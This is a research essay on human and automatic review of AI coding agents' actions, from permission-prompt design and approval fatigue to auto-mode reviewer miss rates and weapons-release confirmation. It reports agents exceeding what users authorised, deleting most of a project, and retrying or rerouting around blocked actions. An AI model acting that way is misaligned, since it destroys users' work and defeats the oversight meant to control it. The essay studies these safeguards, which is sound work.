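Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together. This makes it easier to judge related changes, such as a renamed function and the ten files that use it. The agent has already made the changes by then, so batch review suits edits that the developer can reverse, but not payments or emails. A batch also shouldn't cover too much work. Salerno and colleagues describe a study in which 48 people preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end,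 since one early mistake can spread through the rest of a task. However, people may not catch the most mistakes with the method they prefer.

A request can also let the reviewer change the action instead of just accepting or rejecting it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can ask for a simple confirmation or hand the action back for a person to edit its details or add information. Editing takes longer than clicking, but it is hard to do without reading the details.

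### Showing what the action will do

Many people read only part of a permission prompt. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they check which file the prompt names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. The most important information should therefore go at the top, where people who skim are likely to see it.

About 67% of respondents also said they were less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task. Passi and Singh (2026) explain in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal, and its actions can stray from what the user wanted. A prompt should make such a departure visible. Salerno and colleagues add that it should show whether the user can undo the action and how, and give a stronger warning or ask for a second confirmation if she can't.

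Suppose a developer has asked her agent to fix a failing build. The agent proposes `git clean -fdx`, with the description "Clean the working directory". This command deletes everything in the folder that Git, the program that stores the project's history, isn't tracking. The `x` extends this to files that the developer has told Git to ignore, which often include passwords and local data. A better prompt might look like this:

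| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Effect | Permanently delete 214 files |
| What it affects | `.env` (contains passwords), `survey.db` (changed today) and 212 build files |
| Can you undo it? | The next build will recreate the build files. Git has no copy of `.env` or `survey.db`. |
| Fit with your task | You asked for a fix to the build. Deleting `.env` and `survey.db` doesn't appear necessary. |
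| Choices | Delete only the build files; delete all 214 files; delete nothing |

The agent shouldn't write this text, because its account of its own action may be wrong. Git can list the files that the command would delete without deleting them, so the harness can fill in the first two rows from that list. It should check again just before running the command, in case the files have changed. Judging whether the command fits the task requires a separate model, which will sometimes be wrong, so that judgment is worded cautiously. The option to delete only the build files follows a suggestion by Mitchell and colleagues that people should be able to choose between alternatives at consequential steps.

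Such previews take work to write, and some commands can't be previewed. The script behind `python3 setup.py` could do almost anything, so an accurate prompt would list its effects as unknown and include an option to run it in a sandbox.

The evidence that clearer wording improves decisions is mixed. *Improving Computer Security Dialogs* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2011) tested four existing warnings and two redesigned versions of each with 733 people online. Some of the redesigns improved people's understanding and increased their motivation to take the safest action, but the study didn't show that people responded differently to high and low risks. A prompt with this effect would lead reviewers to catch more harmful actions but also to reject more harmless ones.

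Bravo-Lillo and colleagues found that motivation seemed to predict the safest action better than understanding did. In *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, they note that even experts dismiss warnings they understand if they consider them unimportant. Clearer wording would help a developer who doesn't know what `git clean -fdx` does, but not one who knows and assumes it will be fine this time.

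Plain wording doesn't stay effective for long by itself, either. The warnings in Vance's app store experiment were plainly worded, but students whose warnings always looked the same refused far fewer risky apps after three weeks.

*Usable Security Warnings*, a set of course slides, includes a checklist for designers called NEAT, which stands for necessary, explained, actionable and tested. "Necessary" means checking whether a change to the system could remove or postpone the decision. In this example, the harness could move the files to a recovery folder for a week instead of deleting them, so the developer might not need to answer.

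### Drawing attention to the decisive line

In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested several ways of drawing people's eyes to the important part of a dialog. Some designs only highlighted it. Others blocked the risky choice until users had waited or done something, but let them cancel at any time.

In one of their experiments, people had five minutes to answer as many copies of a dialog as they could. "Yes" was the only answer available. A line of text in the middle of the dialog showed how many copies they had answered, and they had no reason to read it. After about two and a half minutes, that line changed to an instruction to press "no" to finish early. The table shows how many people pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared.

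| Design | Before pressing "yes", people had to | Responded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | Do nothing extra | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | Do nothing extra | 15% |
| Moving highlight with a delay | Wait | 59% |
| Moving highlight with gradual reveal | Wait while the text appeared | 56% |
| Swipe | Move the mouse across the text | 58% |
| Typing | Retype the text | 73% |

Fewer repetitions don't explain the gap. The slower designs left time for only about 22 before the change, but when another group saw the plain dialog just 22 times, only 13% of them responded at once. Good results on first viewing may not last. The yellow text had done surprisingly well in an experiment where people saw it once, but after many repetitions it was hardly better than no highlight.

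This experiment couldn't show how much attention each design had lost, because everyone had already seen many dialogs. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014) repeated it with extra groups that saw fewer dialogs. With the plain dialog and some of the attention-drawing designs, people were less likely to respond to the change after more repetitions. The two designs that forced people to interact with the changing text showed no such decline.

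That is the best evidence that any of these designs keeps working with repetition, but it covers minutes rather than months. The task also had nothing to do with security, and people annoyed by a slow dialog had more reason to look for a way to avoid it. A developer who retypes file names every day might learn to copy them without thinking about what they mean.

In another of the 2013 experiments, having to retype a permission made people less likely to grant it even when it was harmless. Participants, who thought they were reviewing online games, saw a request for either a harmless permission, to store a website cookie, or a dangerous one, to access every file on the computer. With a plain dialog, 57% granted the harmless permission and 51% the dangerous one. When people had to retype the permission, 23% granted the harmless one and 7% the dangerous one.

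Retyping therefore put many people off a harmless request, but it also made approval better evidence that a request was safe. With the plain dialog, people were about 1.1 times as likely to grant the harmless permission as the dangerous one, and with retyping they were about 3.3 times as likely. These figures are rough because only 58 people had to retype anything, and only two of them granted the dangerous permission.

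A longer wait may not help people tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. In the same experiment, increasing the delay from five to ten seconds reduced approval of the harmless permission as much as approval of the dangerous one. With practice, the median time to swipe fell from 37 seconds the first time to less than five, but swiping still added three or four seconds to each answer.

Better timing might add less friction. Vance, quoted by the security company Pindrop, worked with Google's Chrome engineers and found that people were less likely to ignore messages that appeared at a natural pause, such as the end of a video. A coding agent could hold a request until the developer stops typing, although it might sit idle while it waits. Pindrop doesn't report whether the benefit lasted.

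### Typing a name or matching a number

Some services, such as GitHub with its code repositories, already make people type the name of whatever they are about to delete. The name changes from one request to the next, so the person has to look at it, whereas they could type a fixed word such as "DELETE" without checking what they are deleting.

People can delete the wrong thing even when they have to type its name first. In the forum thread *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings*, a commenter describes a system that required the name of a job before deleting it. It had one mishap in three years, when someone meant to delete a secondary job but deleted the primary one. This is a single recollection, with no count of how many jobs people deleted, but it illustrates a weakness in the check. Someone can copy a name from the screen without considering whether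 it's the one she meant. A stricter version would hide the name, ask her what she wants to delete, and go ahead only if her answer matched the command.

Many companies confirm a sign-in by sending an approval request to the employee's phone. An attacker who has stolen her password can trigger these requests repeatedly until she accepts one, which is how someone broke into Uber's systems through a contractor's account in 2022. Number matching protects against this by requiring her to enter on her phone a number shown on the sign-in screen. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for approval requests in its Authenticator app in 2023.

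If an attacker starts the sign-in, the number the employee needs to approve it appears on the attacker's screen, so she can't approve it by reflex. This should work as well on the thousandth request as on the first, because it doesn't depend on her attention. It can still fail if the attacker phones her and reads out the number, or if a fake website relays it to her.

Number matching would do much less for a coding agent's permission prompts. The developer would see the number on the same screen as the command, so entering it would only show that she had found it. This could help confirm that the approval came from a person rather than a program, but it wouldn't help her recognise a dangerous command.

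### Asking for a reason

Mitchell and colleagues propose *reasoning probes*, short questions asked at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so they don't start from it. Their article is a position paper, and they don't test either idea on permission prompts.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested related steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals and gave most participants advice from an AI system. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People who faced one of these steps followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped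 most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Nobody in that experiment had to write down a reason, and the experiment didn't test whether the benefit lasted for weeks. A reviewer who must give a reason sixty times a day will probably end up typing "needed for the task" each time. If each answer takes 20 seconds, she will also spend 20 minutes a day writing something of little value, although an auditor could at least see from the repetition that she had stopped thinking about her answers.

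A question with a right answer would be harder to dismiss. For the `git clean` prompt, the harness could ask the developer which of the listed files Git can't restore, and refuse to run the command if she answers wrong. When she sets the task, she could also list the files that the agent may delete. The harness could then interrupt her only when the agent proposes to delete something else. Writing the list would take her a minute once instead of 20 seconds every time, though she may not foresee every file that matters.

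### When friction backfires

People who find prompts too slow can often turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. A prompt design that catches more harmful actions could therefore make users less safe overall if it leads enough of them to turn prompts off.

Suppose a plain prompt catches 15% of harmful actions and 75% of sessions use prompts. If harmful actions are equally common in all sessions and nothing else stops them, prompts catch about 11% of them overall (0.75 × 15%). A design that catches 45% would still do better overall unless users switched prompts off in at least two-thirds of the sessions that had them. A design that catches only 18% would do worse if users switched prompts off in more than one-sixth of those sessions. A small improvement in the catch rate is therefore not worthwhile if the new design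 annoys many users into switching prompts off.

It makes sense to ask approvers to type something or answer a question only for rare actions that nobody can undo. A developer who has to type a file name once a month has little reason to turn off every prompt, and she is less likely to type it out of habit.

Frequent actions that are easy to undo are better covered by a standing approval than by a separate request each time. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, accepts standing approvals for routine operations, but advises limiting each one to a specific command, set of parameters or resource. It also advises excluding higher-risk operations or asking for confirmation again at regular intervals.

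Frequent, irreversible actions are the hardest to handle, because typing a confirmation or answering questions many times a day would probably become tedious. It's better to make these actions reversible where possible, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. The table lists a starting point for each case.

| | Many times a day | Rarely |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Use a narrow standing approval, or let the reviewer check a batch of changes afterwards. | Show the effect in plain words and let her approve with one click. |
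| **Hard or impossible to undo** | Make the action reversible if possible. Otherwise, ask about small groups before they run, list everything affected, and limit how many requests each reviewer gets. | Ask about each action separately. Show what she can't recover and how the action departs from the task, then have her type the name of what it affects or answer a question about it. |

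## Deciding on blanket approval or automatic review

A standing approval spares a developer from answering the same harmless request every day, but it's easy to keep widening it. In her first week with an agent, she answers every prompt. Then she chooses "don't ask again" for the most common commands. When slightly different commands still interrupt her, she writes a broad rule to cover them all, and one busy afternoon she starts the agent in a mode without prompts. Each step removes a real annoyance, but by the end she has stopped reviewing the agent's actions without ever deciding to.

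### From "don't ask again" to no prompts

Many Claude Code users had taken at least one of these steps by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command or used the mode that bypasses prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

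Most of the rules seem to have been very broad. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which can run whatever code the agent gives it, so Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule practically equivalent. Anthropic's wording leaves some doubt about whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. But they add up to about 48%, close to the 49.5% of users who had a rule, which suggests that almost everyone with a rule had approved nearly anything the agent might run.

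A rule also outlasts the task that prompted it. Someone who allows Python commands while the agent runs a hundred small tests will still have that rule next month, when the agent is working on her customer database. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no product with a good way to narrow permissions after repeated "always allow" clicks. A team can do this by hand, for example by deleting all its rules once a month and restoring only those that people find they still need.

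Blanket approval appears in many accounts of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the action, and six reports involved both problems. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

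The 80 reports make up 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts. This similarity doesn't show that skipping prompts adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 products, nobody counted the sessions that went well, and people who chose to skip prompts may be less willing to complain in public. Still, the 31 reports about uninformative prompts suggest that turning prompts back on wouldn't be enough by itself.

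### Why people stop waiting for prompts

Interruptions are an obvious reason to consider blanket approval or automatic review. Engineers at the healthcare technology company Garner Health used to maintain lists of approved commands by hand, but Claude Code still rejected commands that combined several steps, according to Anthropic's article *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026).

It is almost impossible to rely on a person to approve actions during long unattended runs. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., leaving him three sets of code changes to review. Suppose an agent like this proposes 200 actions an hour for seven hours. Even if only one in 1,000 needs approval, the chance that it works all night without waiting for a person is 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 25%. During the day, the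 same engineer often runs three or four sessions at once.

Output targets add to the pressure. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use its automatic reviewer submit about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive to begin with. Either way, a manager who judges developers by how many changes they finish gives them a reason to stop reading prompts.

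### Narrow rules and sandboxes

These pressures are unlikely to go away, so a team should choose what will replace its prompts before individual developers do. The smallest change is to add narrow rules that let some commands run without a prompt. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide to the automatic reviewer in Codex, recommends allowing precise commands such as `cargo test` rather than everything that begins with `python` or `curl`. A narrow rule can still let unread code run, but it gives the agent much less freedom than a broad one.

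Rules save the most effort when they allow or block an action without asking the user. Yan's participants mostly chose "ask me first", so they still got prompts, and they blocked less overreach than people who had set no rules. Claude Code has a mode that refuses any action that would normally need a prompt, unless a rule already allows it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends this mode for automated builds and restricted environments.

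A sandbox sets firmer limits than a rule. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when Codex runs on a developer's computer, by default it has no network access and can change files only in the current workspace.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The same reduction would leave the reviewer who received 300 requests a day, and had an hour to check them, with 48 requests, or 32 minutes of work at 40 seconds each. The work could take longer than that, because requests to leave a sandbox are often unusual and may take more time to understand.

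But a sandbox doesn't check whether an action is what the user wants. If it gives the agent access to a folder, the agent can delete everything in that folder. Sandboxes that didn't fit the work contributed to 41 of the 290 reports. Some blocked ordinary tests and builds, and the harness then offered to run the failed command outside the sandbox. Repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off, so a badly configured sandbox can cause the fatigue it should prevent.

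*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also presents YoloFS, a prototype that holds back every file change until the user accepts it. The user reviews the actual changes once, at the end of the session. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. Rejecting changes can't undo a password leak, so YoloFS still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

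### How an automatic reviewer decides

In auto mode, Claude Code's version of automatic review, each action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's deny, ask and allow rules. It ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for all Python commands, until the user leaves auto mode.
2. It approves read-only actions and most edits in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and what the agent has done so far, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages, which could contain an attacker's instructions.
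4. A fast first check answers yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it objects, a second check reasons about the action before deciding.
5. If the second check also objects, the action doesn't run. The agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task.

Anthropic tells the reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. The user can also forbid something in conversation, such as publishing code, but a deny rule is safer because the agent may lose that message when it condenses a long session.

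After the automatic reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user for approval again. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Like malware warnings, these prompts are therefore rare and appear when something may be wrong.

The reason in step 5 can matter too. The French technology site Clubic reports an interview in which Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security said that agents refused without an explanation try to reach the same goal by other means, and that Amazon got better results when it told them why an action was forbidden.

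OpenAI's Auto-review for Codex uses a separate agent to judge each request to leave the sandbox, based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects. The agent approves about 99% of these requests.

Reviewers, human or automatic, can also get better evidence, such as a short report of a command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested an automatic approver that received such a report along with the command. The median decision took 3.2 seconds with the report and 3.3 seconds without it, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. The paper describes two harmful commands that auto mode had allowed and this approver blocked.

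The remaining option is to have no check at all, which can be reasonable in a temporary environment that contains nothing valuable and can't reach anything else. Claude Code still enforces deny rules when the user bypasses prompts, so she can forbid the actions she fears most.

### Where the defaults stand

In April 2026, all 21 products surveyed in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* relied on people in some way to approve actions or set limits. Anthropic had just released auto mode as a research preview, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It made auto mode available to all users in July. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude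 apps would follow within a week on three plans.

OpenAI has been more cautious. In May, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), a third-party guide, described the user as the default reviewer of Codex's requests. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* likewise describes Auto-review as an opt-in feature, although OpenAI uses it internally.

Other products differ mainly in their sandboxes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that Cursor and Codex ran shell commands in a sandbox by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot had sandboxes that users had to turn on, and OpenCode had none. A company whose developers use several agents may therefore have a different reviewer and different limits for each, unless it sets them centrally.

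### The argument for replacing the person

The case for automatic review is that people rarely catch harmful actions at a permission prompt and an automatic reviewer catches more, so it should replace human reviewers there.

The first premise is plausible for developers who answer technical prompts while doing other work. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Brandwine argues that people get worse at approving as approvals accumulate, and that human oversight isn't necessarily the gold standard. But Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they had plain descriptions and deciding was their main task. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

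Anthropic's best evidence for the second premise is that auto mode caught 89% of the commands Anthropic had shown to the testers. Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

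This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session. Anthropic doesn't report how often the systems flagged sessions in each mode.

Users also chose their mode at the time, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems. If others do the same, manual sessions will carry more risk of serious harm, however carefully people review the actions. But auto mode sessions may include more actions, which would make their lower rate count for more. The result is some evidence for auto mode, but it doesn't reliably show how large the advantage is.

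Ji and colleagues independently tested auto mode in April 2026 with a benchmark called AmPermBench. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling old computing jobs, with instructions that often left it unclear what the agent should change. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 81% of these. The reviewer model let through 70.3% of the unauthorised actions that reached it.

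| Test of auto mode | Harmful or unauthorised actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, real cases of overreach by its employees' agents | 52 | 17% |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic and Apollo Research, artificial attacks, after improvements | Not reported | 7% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |
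| Ji and colleagues, only actions the reviewer model saw | 91 | 70.3% |

The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The 7% comes from a pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. The miss rate was 12% before Anthropic improved the reviewer in response to Apollo's attacks.

In AmPermBench, the reviewer blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions it saw and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so its decisions barely distinguished between the two. Agents sometimes retried blocked actions one by one, which inflated the second figure, but the result is still bad.

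Ji and colleagues emphasize that they designed their tasks as a stress test and that the results aren't comparable with Anthropic's figures for ordinary work. They tested one agent model in simulated environments, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. They didn't ask people to judge the same actions, so the test doesn't disprove the second premise, but it suggests that the premise holds best for obviously dangerous commands. A user who reads the prompt may know at once which computing job is hers, while the reviewer has to infer it.

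### Objections to replacing the person

Most of the favourable evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, accepted on his blog that constant approval requests don't work, but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He would rather limit the data and tools an agent can reach. Anthropic could answer part of this objection by publishing the commands from the tester study, so outsiders could repeat the test with other people and other reviewers.

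Willison also noted that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how much more work people give their agents. In the tester study, people missed 910 commands and auto mode missed 116. At those rates, auto mode would let through fewer harmful actions than manual approval unless agents proposed nearly eight times as many. Running several agents all day and night could use up much of that margin. That margin would be smaller for ambiguous tasks like those in AmPermBench if people did better than the reviewer there.

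The argument also holds only if people were there just to catch harm. A sign-off can also express consent, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that no model can give consent in the user's place, because only she knows what she wants. Her instructions are often too vague to show whether she would accept a particular action. Anthropic found support for this when it reviewed missed actions, since most of the misses it examined came from misjudging what the user had agreed to.

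However, a click on an unread prompt is also weak evidence of what the user wants. Auto mode can require clearer consent. If it blocks a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, the user has to name the branch to allow it, because telling the agent "you can force-push" isn't enough. Her approval normally covers only that one action. By contrast, when someone approves a whole class of actions in advance, as a commander does with a target list, someone or something else makes the individual choices.

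Responsibility is harder to preserve, because a developer in auto mode never sees most of what her agent does. The Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", but by the standard of Crootof and colleagues, it would be unfair to blame the developer for an action she had no chance to judge. It is fairer to hold her responsible for choices she controlled, such as giving the agent a password it didn't need. An administrator who chose the settings also bears some of the responsibility.

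Amazon gives each internal agent its own identifier and logs which employee it was acting for, so investigators can tell the agent's actions from the employee's. Clubic points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, however fast they work. An automatic reviewer probably wouldn't satisfy that requirement by itself, even if it caught most problems.

The argument therefore supports replacing routine prompts for ordinary coding work, where people catch few problems and can undo most mistakes. It doesn't show that an automatic reviewer should make the final decision on every action.

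### What a person can still add

In the tester study, people caught six dangerous commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised its catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have caught about 17 if they had done as well on the commands auto mode missed as on the rest, so those commands were apparently harder for people too.

Catches like those six would take many hours of review in practice. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions and 1% are harmful. Auto mode would allow nearly 9,900 actions, about 11 of them harmful. A person who reviewed all the allowed actions and caught harmful ones at the testers' rate would catch about half of one on average. She would have to answer roughly 17,000 requests for each extra catch, which would take about 48 hours at ten seconds a request.

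A fresh reviewer who saw only doubtful cases could do better. Auto mode's fast first check missed 6.6% of the real cases of overreach but flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. The slower second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The cases on which the two checks disagree are therefore worth showing to a person.

The same 10,000 actions would include about 810 of these cases, about ten of them harmful. If the reviewer caught 17% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, she would catch nearly two more, or one for every 460 requests. This estimate is rough because it relies on only 52 cases of overreach. If the agent is working for her, she might do considerably better, because many of these cases probably depend on what the user wanted, which she would know. But 810 requests may still be too many, so the team would have to rank them and show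 her only the most doubtful.

If she instead sees the actions that both checks would block, about two-thirds of them would be harmful in this example, so she would have good reason to look closely. But auto mode has already stopped these actions, so she can only correct false alarms or let harm through. Anthropic's testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. They didn't know about the blocks, and a person who saw the reason for one might be more careful. But a team should measure this before letting her overrule auto mode with one click.

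Nuro's engineer had built a simple version of this division of labour before auto mode existed. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. Vorwerck doesn't report how many harmful actions the model or the person caught.

People who now use auto mode still keep some decisions for themselves. The Nuro engineer checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they are sent. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people, and the engineer at Gusto checks each action on live systems by hand. In Claude Code, users can keep a decision for themselves with an ask rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode.

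## Setting up confirmation before a weapon is released

The engineer at Gusto switches back to manual approval when a mistake could damage a live system. A mistaken strike can kill civilians, so armies have a much stronger reason to require a person's confirmation before a weapon is released. But that person may have only seconds to decide and may see only what the software shows her. How well she can prevent a mistaken strike depends on the step at which she confirms and what she can check for herself at that point.

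### From detection to release

The table follows the vehicle from the hypothetical command post through the six steps that lead to a strike. Armies divide the work differently, so it shows one plausible arrangement.

| Step | What happens | Who confirms | What that person can check for herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A sensor picks up a vehicle. | Nobody | Nothing |
| Classification | Software matches the vehicle to a kind of target on the commander's list. | Usually nobody | Whether the raw image fits the label, if anyone opens it |
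| Nomination | The software proposes a strike on the vehicle. | An analyst | How old the information is, and whether another source agrees |
| Check | Staff look for mistakes and for civilians or protected sites nearby. | An analyst or legal adviser | A fresh image and a list of protected sites |
| Authorisation | A commander weighs the military gain against the likely harm to civilians. | The commander | Little directly, but she can question her staff |
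| Release | The weapon fires. | The operator | Whether the scene still matches what the commander authorised |

In a planned strike, these steps can take days and involve many people. An air-defence crew facing an incoming missile may go through all six in a minute at one console.

Several confirmations are safer than one only if the people confirming use different information. Suppose each of three people would catch half of all mistaken targets. If their misses are independent, one mistaken target in eight gets past all three. If they all rely on the same faulty data and miss the same targets, half get past, even though the log shows three approvals in both cases.

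The last operator to confirm can see whether a bus has pulled up beside the vehicle, but she usually can't tell whether the software misidentified the vehicle. A unit should therefore record which question each person answers and what source she uses. Someone who relies only on the software's own picture isn't checking it independently.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, describes the two modes of the Patriot, an American air-defence system, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes.

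During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and both men on board died. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide before they fired.

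The inquiry describes the battery as operating autonomously, meaning that it lacked its own voice and data links to headquarters, not that it fired by itself. Without those links, the crew couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace, which might have helped them recognise the Tornado. The computer's criteria also covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter, based on what Iraq was known to have.

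Patriot crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Their training hadn't focused on spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Nothing in these findings suggests that repeated approvals had made the crew careless, so their training explains the decision to fire better than approval fatigue does.

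On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery had received an order to make its launchers ready in case it needed to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready, without the further decision that the people involved expected to make.

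In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a campaign with about 41,000 coalition flights. A system that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles.

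The board recommended more operator involvement and control. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was already involved, and that didn't prevent the mistake. A crew also needs information that the computer lacks, or enough time to get it.

### Twenty seconds per target

In *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, April 2024), Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects.

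According to these officers, the army gave general approval to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Staff had first checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system was right about 90% of the time. After that, officers didn't have to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the system had listed someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval.

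The army denied this account. It said that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are merely tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the army's records. The 20-second figure comes from people describing their own practice, not from a log of every decision.

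If the account is accurate, the sample of several hundred names could have given a fair estimate of how many people were listed by mistake, but it could not show which ones. At 90% accuracy, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 mistakes. The estimate would also no longer apply if the army lowered the threshold for inclusion, and one officer said the size of the list depended on where the army set that threshold.

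Reviewers reportedly spent most of the 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women members. This let them catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. Even a reviewer who always did this check perfectly would have missed most of the errors that matter.

### Approval times in the campaign against Iran

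The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. By comparison, the coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit its first 2,000 or so, according to a researcher quoted in the Bulgarian article *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (Banker, 2026).

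There is no reliable public figure for how long anyone took to approve a target in Iran. The numbers that come closest describe aims, or the whole process:

- An anonymous defence technology expert told the reporters whose work Banker draws on that planning and approval used to take hours or days. He described seconds and minutes as the goal.
- Newsbeast's *ΗΠΑ και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that the director of the US agency for satellite intelligence wants 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target.
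- NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) reports that the time from finding a target to striking it fell from as much as 72 hours to a few hours. This includes far more than the approval.

A spokesman for US Central Command said that AI helps soldiers make better decisions faster, and NDTV reports that people still made the decision to fire. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The reports don't establish how many people approved targets, how many proposals they rejected, or how many targets they had approved before the war began. The last number matters most for the first day, because an army can spend months preparing a target list and then strike everything on it within hours.

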